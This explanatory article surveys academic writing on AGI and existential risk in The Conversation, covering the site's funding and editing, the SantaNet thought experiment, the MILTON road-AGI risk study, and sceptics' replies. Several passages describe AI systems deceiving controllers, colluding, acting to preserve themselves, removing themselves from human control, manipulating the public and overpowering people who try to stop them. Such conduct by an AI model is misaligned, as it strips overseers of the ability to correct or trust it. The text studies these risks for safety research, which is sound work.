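# Academic articles in The Conversation on artificial general intelligence and existential risk

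## How The Conversation publishes academics on AI risk

The Conversation is a non-profit news website that publishes articles written by academics and edited by journalists. It began in Melbourne in March 2011, and The Conversation's *Media Kit* (2026) dates the UK edition to 2013 and the US edition to 2014. Editions for France and South Africa followed in 2015, New Zealand, Canada and Indonesia in 2017, Spain in 2018 and Brazil in 2023. Since at least 2014, its authors have written about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that could do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. They disagree about whether anyone will build it, whether people could control it, and whether it could end humanity.

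Academics' articles in The Conversation are somewhere between research papers and newspaper columns. How much readers should trust them depends partly on how the site produces them.

### Money, authors and editors

Andrew Jaspan, a newspaper editor, and Jack Rejtman founded The Conversation. In an introduction for new readers, The Conversation presents itself as a remedy for a market failure in which the press gave too much room to vested interests and loud opinion while thousands of experts went unheard. In an account written for the site's tenth anniversary and published there, an insider recalls academics who had vowed never to deal with the media again after seeing reporters distort their work.

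In *The Conversation's 10th anniversary*, Jaspan describes asking all 39 Australian vice-chancellors to fund the site through a yearly membership priced by university size. All of them eventually joined. In Australia and New Zealand, universities are now the second-largest source of income. The Conversation's *Stakeholder Report 2025* (2025) attributes 52% of funding to reader donations, trusts and foundations, and 39% to university members and research partners. The rest comes from sources such as job listings, training and newsletter advertising.

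Member universities pay The Conversation and get publicity in return. The Conversation Trust (UK) (2025), the charity behind the UK edition, reports 89 member universities and says part of its work is helping them demonstrate research impact. Everyone involved therefore has a reason to want readers, but that doesn't obviously favour one answer about AI over another. In 2025, the foundations behind the Australian edition funded coverage of subjects such as cities, refugees and the energy transition.

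The Conversation's *Global Editorial Guidelines* (2021) require an author to work at, or have a formal tie to, an accredited university or research body, and the regional editor decides which institutions qualify. Authors will normally be at least PhD candidates. Outside exceptional circumstances, they may write only on subjects where they have "significant research expertise". A philosopher, a machine-learning researcher and a specialist in accident prevention can each claim expertise in part of a question like whether AI could cause human extinction, and all three will appear under the same kind of byline.

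Editors usually initiate articles. Misha Ketchell, who edits the Australian edition, explains in The Conversation's *Impact Report* (2026) for April to June that staff ask academics to write about issues in the news, and that editors turn technical journal articles into plain English. Staff also check facts. The lead author must then approve the finished piece, including the headline, pictures and captions, so an academic has agreed to any alarming headline about AI on the site. Newspapers seldom give outside contributors this much control.

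Authors must disclose any affiliation or funding that is relevant to their subject, or that a reader might think is relevant. Research grants, political ties and shares in a relevant company all count. The declaration appears beside the article, mostly to inform readers. Editors look for a different author only when a conflict is too serious to work around. An academic who hides a conflict may not be allowed to write for The Conversation again.

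Journalists check The Conversation's articles, but the articles are not peer reviewed. In peer review, a journal sends a manuscript to independent specialists, who can demand changes to the method or advise the editor to reject it. According to The Conversation's *Impact Report* (2025) for the last quarter of that year, the Australian and New Zealand operation also reviews its work internally and has an Editorial Board of senior academics to oversee it, but overseeing a whole site is different from having two referees examine one argument. An article may report peer-reviewed findings, but its forecasts and recommendations are, in the guidelines' words, "the personal opinions of the experts named".

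*Frames of AI & Robotics in Explanatory Journalism*, a project at Toronto Metropolitan University, uses theories of gatekeeping and of professional fields to study when an academic's explanatory article becomes journalism, and for whom.

The guidelines also affect how academics can respond to one another. Editors will consider a new, evidence-based analysis that contradicts an earlier article, but will generally turn down a piece that only rebuts parts of one. Complaints lead to a correction when the editor and author agree that there is a factual error. A prediction that AGI will arrive within decades is not a factual error when it is published, even if the reasoning behind it is weak, so an academic who disagrees with an article on AI risk usually has to write a new one. Editors undertake to publish a range of informed views over time, but this does little for someone who reads only one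 article. They also undertake to avoid "unjustified fear-mongering", particularly around health and crime, but this doesn't settle how to treat articles on AI risk, because their authors disagree about whether fear of AI is justified.

### Readers and reprints

The site averages 47 million page views a month across all editions, according to the media kit. Australia and New Zealand averaged 10.4 million a month from April to June 2026, down from the 14.65 million reported for January to March in The Conversation's *Impact Report* (2026), although the number of articles rose from 1,112 to 1,252. The UK charity reports about 109 million reads in the year to July 2025, and The Conversation's *2025 Impact Report* (2025), which covers the US edition, gives more than 119 million over twelve months.

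About two in five page views of The Conversation's Australian edition occur on other websites that reprint its articles. The edition gets 7.3 million page views a month on its own site and 12 million including reprints. More than 1,100 outlets reprinted its Australian and New Zealand articles in 2025. One of them, the popular-science site ScienceAlert, added 8.6 million page views.

Reprints are free under a Creative Commons "Attribution/No derivatives" licence. The Conversation's *Republishing guidelines* set the conditions, which remain in the July 2026 version. Republishers must credit the authors, their institutions and The Conversation. Online copies must also link back and include a page counter, an invisible one-pixel image used to track where the copy is running. Republishers may edit for time, place and house style, but need the author's approval for further changes. They may drop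 or replace the pictures.

The "SantaNet" article shows how quickly other outlets can republish a piece from The Conversation. In *The ghost of Christmas yet to come*, Thompson, Salmon and colleagues (2020) imagined an AGI that takes over Santa's deliveries and does great harm with good intentions. The piece is dated 23 December 2020. The news site Australian Times had it online at 09:17 that morning, and the Indian magazine Down To Earth ran it the same day, according to the magazine's page for Scott McLean, one of the five authors. ScienceAlert also reprinted it. The republishers paid nothing, and a team of safety researchers in Australia could hardly have reached those readers so fast by any other route.

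The copies differ slightly from the original article. Down To Earth's *The ghost of Christmas yet to come* kept the original headline about an AI that "might end up destroying the world", but added a subheading in which scientists had identified "behaviours by the AI general intelligence system", although no such system existed. The original makes clear from the start that the team was imagining what a machine Santa might do, but a reader who saw only the subheading could mistake this for a laboratory finding. Australian Times used a stock photograph and put "The Conversation" in the byline, where the authors' names should ideally go under the guidelines.

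ScienceAlert's reprint also drops the original's links to three articles for further reading, the last of them about Australians' low trust in AI. It goes straight from the closing joke to the author credits. This is a small loss in a Christmas piece, but such links are one of the few ways a reader of a single article gets to the rest of the debate.

Missing disclosures are a bigger worry. The republishing conditions cover credit, links and the counter but not the authors' disclosure statement, so a republisher can follow every rule and leave it out. Readers who want to know who funds the authors then have to go back to the original, and print readers may not have a link to it, because print reprints need not carry one. Corrections can also be missing from republished copies, because The Conversation promises to inform republishers of them but cannot update the copies itself.

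The University of the Sunshine Coast's research catalogue also has a copy of the piece. It correctly labels it a "magazine article", which distinguishes the thought experiment from the team's journal papers. The record lists Jason Thompson as first author, whereas ScienceAlert lists Paul Salmon first. It also gives a licence that would allow adapted versions, which The Conversation's own licence forbids.

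### What the main terms mean

The SantaNet article opens by describing AGI as having "intellectual capabilities far beyond those of humans". AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task is more usually called superintelligence. AGI normally means AI that meets the lower bar of matching people across the full range of such tasks. The difference matters because an argument that people could never control a mind far beyond their own has little bearing on a machine with the abilities of an ordinary office worker, unless there is some further reason to think that such a machine would soon become superintelligent.

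Narrow AI is AI for a particular task, such as playing chess. A chess program may beat every human player but be unable to book a train ticket. Large language models (LLMs), the basis of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are harder to classify. An LLM is a neural network that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. This task is as narrow as chess, yet the resulting system can translate, write software and discuss philosophy. That is one reason academics can look at the same product and disagree about how close AGI is.

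In an interview for Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), defined an existential risk as something that might wipe humanity out or "permanently and drastically reduce our potential for future flourishing". Under this definition, a catastrophe that people survive would still count if it closed off most of what they might have achieved.

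### The arguments of 2012 to 2014

Much of the reasoning that later authors used or attacked was already in circulation by 2012. CSER's *AI — Can we keep it in the box?* (5 August 2012) compares AI to a suspicious package. People now send robots to deal with such packages, which raises the question of what to do if the robot is the danger. The essay quotes the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who answered the question of whether computers will ever be as smart as people with "Yes, but only briefly". Vinge thought nothing would hold machines at the human level once they reached it. He called the sudden leap beyond that level the technological singularity and expected it to go badly for people. The essay is more hopeful in one respect, because it holds that people still have some control over what this package contains.

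CSER's founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the scientist Martin Rees. A University of Cambridge article on their plans for the centre summarises Price and Tallinn's argument. Biology has already produced general intelligence in a container the size of a skull, so it is physically possible and the complexity it requires has an upper limit. Computing power keeps rising, and they argued that it would be irresponsible to assume it will never reach that limit. The critical moment might come when computers can write programs and develop their own technology as well as people can, because each improvement could then lead to further ones. The mathematician Jack Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

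The scenario does not involve malice. Price compared it to the situation of gorillas, which are dying out because people control their environment and have other uses for it.

The brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible, but not that faster computers will achieve it, since a powerful machine still needs the right program and the argument includes little about where that program would come from. Price and Tallinn stressed the uncertainty themselves and saw it as a reason to fund research. Price added that if academics think the topic sounds too much like science fiction for serious study, any real danger goes unexamined.

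Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (Bostrom, 2014) for The Conversation in September 2014, soon after his book on superintelligence. In it, he discussed where the program for a superintelligent machine might come from. He cited a survey of leading AI researchers that gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050, defined as a machine that could do most people's jobs at least as well as a typical person. Bostrom did not think 2050 was a crazy estimate, but warned that the real date could be much sooner or very much later.

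His five routes are these:

- Borrow enough of the brain's basic principles to build a "neuromorphic" AI, without copying the biological details.
- Work intelligence out mathematically, from first principles.
- Use brute computing force, for instance with genetic algorithms, which breed better programs by trial and selection.
- Emulate a whole brain: preserve it, slice it, scan the slices, reconstruct the connections and run the result on a computer.
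- Improve human intelligence first, through genetic engineering and better institutions, and let the smarter people build the machines.

Bostrom mainly cares about how well the builders would understand what they had built. He therefore prefers the mathematical route, ideally with proofs about how the system will behave as it grows more intelligent. He calls the neuromorphic and brute-force routes undesirable because either could succeed without such understanding. LLMs look like a mixture of those two, since they are neural networks loosely modelled on biology and depend on enormous computing power rather than the theory Bostrom had hoped for.

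Bostrom says less in the article about why a superintelligence would do harm. His one example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that would need a physically impossible amount of computing power. "As best we can tell, it would destroy the world", he writes, but he gives no reason, so a reader who doubted the danger in 2014 would have had to look for one in the book.

That reader's impression might also have depended on which copy they found. The version on The Conversation opens with something close to a flat prediction that machines will have superhuman intelligence one day, and "the only reasons this may not occur" are that some other technology or disaster destroys us first. The Live Science reprint, also under Bostrom's name, is less certain, with "This is of course not certain to occur" at the same spot. The text may have changed between reprints, or someone at Live Science may have softened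 it with Bostrom's approval.

Bostrom ends with what he calls the control problem, making sure that superintelligent agents are safe and beneficial, and recommends it to "some of our generation's best mathematical talent". The SantaNet article, published six years later, links to his. It calls for controls inside the machine, but also on its designers and on the organisations and infrastructure around it, which is work for people other than mathematicians.

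## Paul Salmon's case for preparing before AGI arrives

Paul Salmon, who co-wrote the SantaNet article, is a professor of human factors at the University of the Sunshine Coast (UniSC) in Queensland. His field, known in full as human factors and ergonomics, is the science of how people, machines and organisations work together, and its practitioners use it to design for safety. Salmon studied accidents before he turned to AI. According to UniSC's *Professor Paul Salmon*, his grants have paid for work on railway level crossings, road trauma, injuries in outdoor activities and illicit dark-net markets. In 2020 the Australian Research Council gave his team $460,522 to study how to manage the risks of AGI.

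After a collision at a level crossing, a researcher with this training asks what the driver did, but also whether drivers could see the warning lights, whether anyone had reported near misses, and who was responsible for acting on the reports. The driver, the crossing, the railway company and its rules form a sociotechnical system, meaning a technology plus the people, organisations, rules and other technologies it works among. A weakness anywhere in the system may call for a new control, the safety engineering term for any measure that prevents or limits harm, from a design rule to a law. Salmon's articles for The Conversation apply this approach to AGI.

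### Three sets of controls

In *To protect us from the risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, Salmon, Hancock and Carden (January 2019) cited estimates that AGI would arrive between 2029 and the end of the century. By AGI they meant a machine with human-level intelligence that could learn, adapt and improve itself. They thought the improvement might be exponential, in which case superintelligence could follow quickly. They called AGI's eventual arrival almost certain but gave no argument for this.

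The team has since cited different dates for AGI's arrival. UniSC's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, the web page for the grant project, refers to a consensus that AGI will exist by 2050, and a later paper by the team cites estimates of 2040 to 2070. Such a wide range is a reason to start early, but it doesn't set a deadline. The 2019 article called "the next decade or so" critical, and nearly eight years of that have passed.

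Salmon and his co-authors expected harm to come from competence, not malice, a point they took from the MIT professor Max Tegmark. An AGI tasked with preventing HIV might kill everyone who carries the virus. A military drone might wipe out a whole community to ensure it destroyed one target. An environmental AGI might eliminate the people who cause climate change. Each machine achieves its goal without regard for anything its designers failed to specify. The examples leave out how a medical system would get the means to kill millions of people.

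Laws and social pressure restrain people partly through their consciousness, emotions and moral values. An AGI could do harm without having any of these, so the authors thought that existing controls would not be enough. (The project page goes further and predicts that AGI will have its own "worries" and "feelings", but the argument doesn't need this.) They called for three sets of controls:

- **Controls on developers**, so that they build safe systems. One example, which the team later found in the research literature, is a board that reviews risky AI research.
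- **Controls inside the AGI**, such as common sense, morals and decision rules. A medical AGI might have a rule against any plan that kills patients.
- **Controls in the wider system**, such as regulation, codes of practice and monitoring. A hospital might require a doctor to approve whatever the AGI prescribes.

The authors also described a way to find missing controls. Researchers model the existing controls and how an AGI would probably behave among them, then look for dangers. They design new controls and run the model again to see whether the dangers have gone. Engineers modelling a new railway signal know what it does, but researchers have to guess how an AGI would behave, and much of the team's later work has gone into making that guess more detailed.

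### SantaNet, step by step

In their SantaNet article for The Conversation, Salmon and his colleagues gave the machine the single goal of delivering gifts to all the world's deserving children in one night.

SantaNet has to identify which children have been naughty or nice, so it might covertly watch them all year. It also has to decide what counts as nice. The world has about two billion children under 14, and SantaNet's job gets easier as fewer of them qualify. It could therefore reward only children who were good all year by its own moral standards. It could also make those standards stricter or give children incentives to misbehave.

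AI workers then replace the elves in making toys, and SantaNet's goals probably don't include the elves' welfare. Because its only goal concerns presents, SantaNet might use up all of Earth's resources making them. This is a version of Bostrom's paperclip problem, in which an AGI built to maximise paperclip production turns the planet into a paperclip factory. SantaNet might also mine huge amounts of coal, which naughty children traditionally get.

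The authorities might deny SantaNet's drones access to airspace on Christmas Eve, and parents might object to finding one in a child's bedroom. SantaNet has a reason to overcome anyone who tries to stop it. It might also meet other AGIs working on climate change or food security. If their goals conflict with its own, they might fight. If they cooperate, they might conclude that their goals require far fewer people, or no grown-ups at all.

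The authors end by calling for the three sets of controls, but leave readers to work out which control would prevent which failure. One way to match them up is this:

| What SantaNet does | A control that might prevent it | Where the control belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Watches children covertly | Privacy law, with audits of the data it collects | Wider system |
| Judges children by its own morals | A definition of "good" that people set and SantaNet cannot change | Inside the AGI |
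| Raises the bar or encourages bad behaviour | A duty to test, before release, whether it can succeed by shrinking its task | Developers |
| Uses up resources and mines coal | A built-in cap on materials, plus mining permits | Inside the AGI and wider system |
| Flies where authorities forbid it | A rule to give up a delivery when refused, plus a way to ground the drones | Inside the AGI and wider system |
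| Fights or plots with other AGIs | Joint testing, and limits on what AGIs may arrange with each other | Developers and wider system |

Some of these failures look easy to prevent. SantaNet can raise the standard only because its designers let it judge who is deserving, and a careful designer could spot that in the design. Grounding the drones is harder. Writing about the startled parents, the authors say that "Confrontations with a super-intelligent system will have only one outcome." If so, an aviation authority would lose too, and controls in the wider system would work only while people could still overpower the AGI. The article doesn't address this problem.

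A thought experiment like this can show that a kind goal is compatible with terrible methods, because that takes only one coherent story. It can also reveal instructions that a designer forgot to give. It can't show how likely the disaster is, because the authors assume that someone gives a very powerful machine a single goal and few limits. It also can't test a control, since the authors would have to make up SantaNet's response too.

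### The research behind the articles

The team meanwhile searched three databases in August 2020 for peer-reviewed journal articles on the subject, for a review titled *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021). They selected 16 articles from 136 records and the reference lists of the relevant ones. Eight were philosophical discussions, five used some kind of modelling, two assessed existing standards or laws, and one was a survey. Only three of the 16 described what the AGI would do.

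They sorted the risks into six categories: AGI escaping its owners' control, unsafe goals, a race that leads developers to build unsafe AGI, poor ethics, inadequate management, and existential risks. These categories overlap because existential risk describes how bad an outcome is, while the other five are mostly possible causes. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) presents the list as one of the frameworks in its collection.

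McLean and colleagues concluded that there was little peer-reviewed work. They found little partly because they excluded conference papers, which they acknowledge are a standard way to publish in computer science. They also assumed that someone will create AGI, so the review isn't evidence that anyone will.

In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021) considered what fifteen categories of human-factors method could contribute to designing a system like Prometheus, Tegmark's hypothetical AGI. They found that all fifteen could help, although some methods would need extending. This isn't very surprising, because they specialise in human factors. Applying the methods to a particular machine would be a more informative test.

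In *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, McLean, King and colleagues (2023) forecast the risks of MILTON, an imaginary AGI that manages the roads of one Australian state in about 2050. The government owns MILTON and a team of technicians monitors it. It controls driverless cars, road signs and surveillance systems, while many people still drive themselves. MILTON's goals cover safety, efficiency, the environment and the economy.

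In a series of workshops, the researchers drew three networks. One showed the tasks involved in running the roads, another showed 33 kinds of people, organisations and machines, and the third showed 41 kinds of information they would need. They then "broke" the links between tasks, and between MILTON and everyone else, and asked what would go wrong if information didn't get through. If crash data doesn't reach car makers, for example, they can't use it to design safer cars. If MILTON's plans don't reach its human controllers, they don't know what it is about to do and may lose control of it.

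The team identified 363 risks this way. Most concerned road safety and efficiency, while 21 involved MILTON removing itself from human control. Another 73 could damage public relations, a kind of risk the team had not seen in earlier AGI research. MILTON would have no direct connection to cyclists or pedestrians, so it might try to influence them through social media. The team imagines it running a campaign to get human drivers off the road.

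The figure of 363 depends heavily on how many links the researchers drew, and it doesn't measure how dangerous MILTON would be. Nobody outside the team checked the model. The researchers list this as a limitation, but add that no experts on AGI road management exist. The model also leaves out cyberattacks and any interactions between road users that didn't involve MILTON. Still, the exercise produced a more specific result than SantaNet did, a requirement that controllers be able to see the AGI's plans, its simulations and what it is aware of.

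The team also studied an imaginary AGI combat drone, first in a conference paper, *Summoning the demon* (2023), and then in a journal article, *When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2024). The article identified five types of risk: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, superintelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. The military's existing design processes could manage most of the performance risks, but conventional safety management has never had to deal with misaligned goals or superintelligence. For the other four types, Salmon and colleagues again recommended creating controls on developers, inside the AGI and in the wider system.

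The grant project aimed to design and test controls of each kind. The MILTON and drone studies identify risks but leave most of the controls for later work.

### Five comforting myths

Salmon returned to The Conversation in February 2025, during the week of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Sixty countries signed a declaration there on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Salmon, in *Nobody wants to talk about AI safety*, blamed governments' and the public's disregard for AI safety on five myths. His university republished the article as UniSC's *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*. The myths are:

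1. AGI is just science fiction.
2. Today's narrow AI is not worth worrying about.
3. Today's AI isn't very clever, so it is easy to control.
4. Regulation is enough to make AI safe.
5. The risk comes from the AI itself.

Salmon is inconsistent about AGI. He writes that "it is not certain it will ever be developed" and, a few lines later, that it "will eventually be with us". His evidence is that many experts think AGI is close and that developers say they know what technical work remains, which supports the cautious version better. (Some people now say AGI has already arrived.)

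Salmon has more evidence of harm from today's AI than from AGI. He links current systems to fatal crashes, cyber incidents, encouragement of suicide and biased decisions, and cites MIT's AI Incident Tracker as showing that such harms are increasing. Wider use and better reporting could explain some of the increase, but people still need protection from these harms.

Salmon replies to those who call AI "dumb" that it doesn't matter whether AI is truly intelligent. Existing systems have deceived people, colluded, hacked and acted to preserve themselves, which can do harm either way. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks LLMs must be harmless because they only match patterns, but it is less helpful on extinction. A faulty brake can kill someone without any intelligence, but an AI would need a great deal of ability to defeat people who were trying to stop it. Existential risk therefore depends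 heavily on how capable AI is, whether or not we call it intelligent.

Salmon calls the European Union's AI Act a step in the right direction and adds a long list of other controls, including standards, training, security and incident reporting. He doesn't name anyone who believes the myth that regulation would be enough by itself, so it's hard to tell how common that belief is.

Salmon thinks the belief that risk comes from the AI itself is perhaps the most entrenched of the five. In 2019 he and his co-authors focused on the AGI, with controls inside and around it. In 2025 he treated AI as one component of a sociotechnical system and wanted people to manage how the components interact. Harm can occur even when each component does its job. For example, a navigation app might cause a traffic jam outside a school by sending every driver down the quickest street. Salmon expects interactions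 between AI systems to matter more as AI agents spread, but says researchers have done little work on these interactions.

Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, has reached a similar view from engineering. He objects that "AI safety" treats AI as the whole system when it is only a component: "Stop waiting for AI to be safe. Start building systems that are" (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

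### Designing controls for a machine that doesn't exist

McLean and colleagues argued in their 2021 review that the work can't wait. Following Bostrom, they wrote that people may get only one chance to manage AGI properly, because the first AGI could quickly redesign itself. They acknowledged that such a redesign is also a problem for their own proposal, since controls that suit the first version may not work on the next. They added that nobody can accurately forecast an AGI's risks without knowing its specifications.

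They have dealt with this by writing the specifications themselves, so their results apply to the machine they imagined, and real machines may differ. MILTON belongs to a government and has one job, and a dedicated team of controllers oversees it. Companies have since sold general-purpose LLMs to the public, for uses that nobody could list in advance.

Controls inside an AGI depend on how it works, and an engineer told to add "common sense" or "morals" still wouldn't know how to build them. Controls on developers and in the wider system depend much less on how the AGI works. A government can set up an air accident investigator without knowing which aircraft will crash, and it could set up one for AI accidents in the same way. These controls seem to be the strongest part of Salmon's case, and his field has the most experience with them.

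Carden gives another answer in *Managing the risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Salmon et al., 2023), for which ten human-factors researchers independently answered the same three questions. He expects narrow AI to develop into AGI gradually, so researchers can assess each new ability as it appears without having to foresee the finished machine. But gradual development fits poorly with the idea that people will get only one chance, because it would leave time to correct mistakes. If AGI comes suddenly instead, there may be no time for Carden's assessments.

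### Controls that an AGI might get around

Unlike most hazards in road and aviation safety, an AGI might look for ways around the controls placed on it. People do this too, and Salmon has used human-factors methods to look for ways to disrupt dark-net markets, where traders have every reason to adapt. But unlike those traders, an AGI might be cleverer than the people trying to control it.

The ten researchers disagree about how well their methods would work for AGI. Hancock, Salmon's co-author in 2019, expects an AGI to defeat the limits people place on it, perhaps within attoseconds (billionths of a billionth of a second). Gemma Read, who worked on SantaNet, thinks people probably won't be able to monitor a superintelligent system directly, so many traditional human-factors concepts could become redundant. McLean points out that most of the methods are slow and produce a static picture,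 and wants to combine them with computer simulations. Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University doesn't believe AGI is possible. Salmon is more optimistic, and suspects that AI safety researchers don't fully understand what his field can do.

Deception is a particular difficulty for the broken-links method. The MILTON researchers asked what would happen if information failed to arrive, but a deceptive AGI could send its controllers a false plan on time, and every link would look intact. The researchers did consider that MILTON might hide data about its poor performance, and proposed giving the controllers access to its "mind". That would help only if the controllers could tell whether what they saw there was true.

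Other researchers have begun to apply similar methods to AI, including STAMP, an accident model developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses it to examine how people could lose control of AI, whether through a sudden escape from a laboratory or a gradual dependence on machines. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) identifies more everyday problems. Slow monitoring can make an otherwise effective control useless, routine variations in how people run a system can weaken its safeguards, and outsiders may be unable to verify who is responsible for what.

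All of these problems can arise without a scheming superintelligence. A warning that arrives an hour late is also useless against a confused AI agent, and developers can measure those delays now.

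## Sceptics' replies and the panel of five academics

At the end of May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a 22-word statement. Its signatories wanted the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the "godfathers of AI". Three academics answered them in The Conversation that year.

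### Replies to the extinction statement

Nello Cristianini, in *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct?*, accepted that the signatories meant well but complained that none of them had explained how extinction would happen. Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, went through the eight kinds of risk on the Center's website, such as manipulated news and oppressive regimes. Only "weaponisation" looked to him like a possible route to extinction. Even there, the Center's main worry seemed to be chemical weapons, which treaties already ban. When US senators twice asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for his worst-case scenario, he replied that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". (The headline is from Gizmodo's reprint, and anyone who clicks on it hoping for an answer will be disappointed.)

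The request was fair, because Salmon and his co-authors had offered scenarios in 2019 but skipped the step where a medical AI gets the means to kill millions. One possible defence is that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess program without knowing which moves it will use to win. This defence works only if AI is already far better than people at the contest in question, which the sceptics doubt.

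Michael Timothy Bennett, who researches AGI, was less charitable about motives, arguing in an article that Freethink reprinted as *No, AI probably won't kill us all* that fear could be good for business. Researchers had published almost everything a competitor needed to copy ChatGPT. Altman had suggested that the US government license companies to train AI, which would help keep small competitors out.

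This is a good reason to look closely at any rules that AI companies ask for, but it does little to justify dismissing the danger, because people can profit from a warning that is true. Bennett also cites Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI research, as unconvinced by the talk of doom. But Meta was also a competitor, with its own reasons to oppose licences.

Bennett's other arguments are about the technology. The models behind ChatGPT needed immense amounts of data to form concepts that people pick up from a few examples. Bennett also rejects the assumption, made in many catastrophe scenarios, that enough intelligence brings limitless power: "If this was true, more scientists would be billionaires." A mind depends on a body and its surroundings, which limit what it can do.

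The joke is a good reply to anyone who thinks cleverness is enough. It works less well against software, because a company can run many copies of a clever program but can't copy a clever scientist. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had used swarms of 10,000 AI agents on mathematics by October 2026.

Nir Eisikovits, of the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston, objected to comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. COVID-19 had killed almost 7 million people, and the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had probably killed more than 200,000. In Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think*, he wrote that AI was nowhere near able to do such damage. He considered an AI that shuts down phone networks and traffic lights so that nobody else can get a table at a popular restaurant. He thought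 existing AI couldn't plan the steps and didn't have independent access to enough infrastructure.

The point about planning is out of date. *AI, Cryptography and the Urgent Race to Rekey* (Hutchison, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics in September 2026 after working on it for about 88 hours. The point about access depends on what people choose to connect AI to, and those choices can change.

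Eisikovits worried about a threat that was "existential" in the philosophical sense. In his view, people will lose practice at making judgments if algorithms decide whom to hire and who gets a loan. Less will happen by chance if recommendation engines choose what people come across. Students will lose a way of learning to think if ChatGPT puts an end to writing assignments. He expected humanity to survive, but in an impoverished state. This would count as an existential risk in the usual sense only if the loss were drastic and permanent, but it resembles the "enfeeblement" that Salmon's team later listed among the risks of an AGI combat drone.

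### Five experts and one question

In October 2025 The Conversation asked five academics at Australian institutions whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no. Their answers appear in *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (2025), by Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, which the University of Melbourne's listing dates to 5 October. The introduction cites Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will lead to human extinction within three decades.

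Aaron Snoswell, who studies AI accountability at Queensland University of Technology, called current systems "stochastic parrots", meaning that they imitate intelligence by predicting what is likely to come next. He thought recent gains were incremental and unsustainable, and that the real risk was people making poor choices about how to build and use AI. Simon Coghlan, a digital ethicist at the University of Melbourne, saw little evidence that a superintelligence capable of global devastation was coming soon, and thought LLMs lacked a reliable understanding of logic, facts and concepts. Both allowed that a future breakthrough might change the outlook.

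Sarah Vivienne Bentley, who works on responsible innovation at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, said no for another reason. People write the code, pay for the development and make the rules, so any threat "would appear to be human, not machine".

On the other side, Niusha Shafiabady of Australian Catholic University argued that leading models were rapidly gaining general abilities, which made large-scale misuse more likely and could erode people's control over AI. She cited the 2023 statement, surveys of researchers, and governments' acknowledgement of "catastrophic" risks in the Bletchley Declaration. She wanted enforceable "red lines", testing before release and independent evaluation. Seyedali Mirjalili, a professor of AI at Torrens University, was more worried about people destroying civilisation with AI than about AI doing so by itself. He said AI weapons could reduce human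 control and start an arms race, or even a world war. He wanted limits on military uses, with mandatory human oversight where the risk is high. His answer comes closest to the specific pathway that Cristianini had asked for, although a world war would not necessarily cause extinction.

Mirjalili says yes because people may misuse AI, while Bentley says no because any threat comes from people. They could agree on the facts and still give opposite answers. Shafiabady might have been the only clear yes if The Conversation had asked whether AI might destroy humanity on its own initiative. If the question had been whether people might bring about a catastrophe with AI, Bentley and perhaps Snoswell could have joined the two who said yes.

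Startup Daily's *We asked 5 experts if AI is an existential risk* (2025) reported the panel's three-to-two split as a percentage, with "60% said no" in the headline. If one of the three had changed their mind, the headline would have been 60% yes. The answers of five people an editor invited can show a range of arguments, but not how common each view is among academics.

Bentley's point that people are responsible for AI helps in deciding whom to regulate, but human responsibility doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. People design nuclear weapons, pay for them and decide whether to use them, yet few would conclude that these weapons pose no existential risk. Salmon also rejects the idea that the risk comes from the AI itself, and he is among those calling for preparation. Moreover, people don't write an LLM's behaviour the way they write ordinary code. They write a training program, and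 often discover what the model can do only by testing it.

Snoswell disclosed that he had been on a team that received OpenAI funding in 2024–2025 for a project on measuring moral competence in AI agents. The project has since ended. A research centre's reprint of the article by Snoswell and colleagues, dated a day later, omits the disclosure. If Bennett is right about the industry's incentives, the OpenAI funding should have pushed Snoswell towards alarm, but he answered no.

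### Are LLMs only matching patterns?

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked AI models for being unable to multiply numbers consistently. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, level with the world's best high-school students. Snoswell and Coghlan wrote their answers when AI was at roughly that stage.

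In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had built it with Claude over about 41 days. Hutchison says the version for computer checking is 17 million lines long. The maintainers of the checking software certified it the next day.

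On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from a list of about 4,000. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counted 63% as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. 42% had a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Only 21% were counterexamples, so the models were mostly doing more than searching for a single case that breaks a rule. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level.

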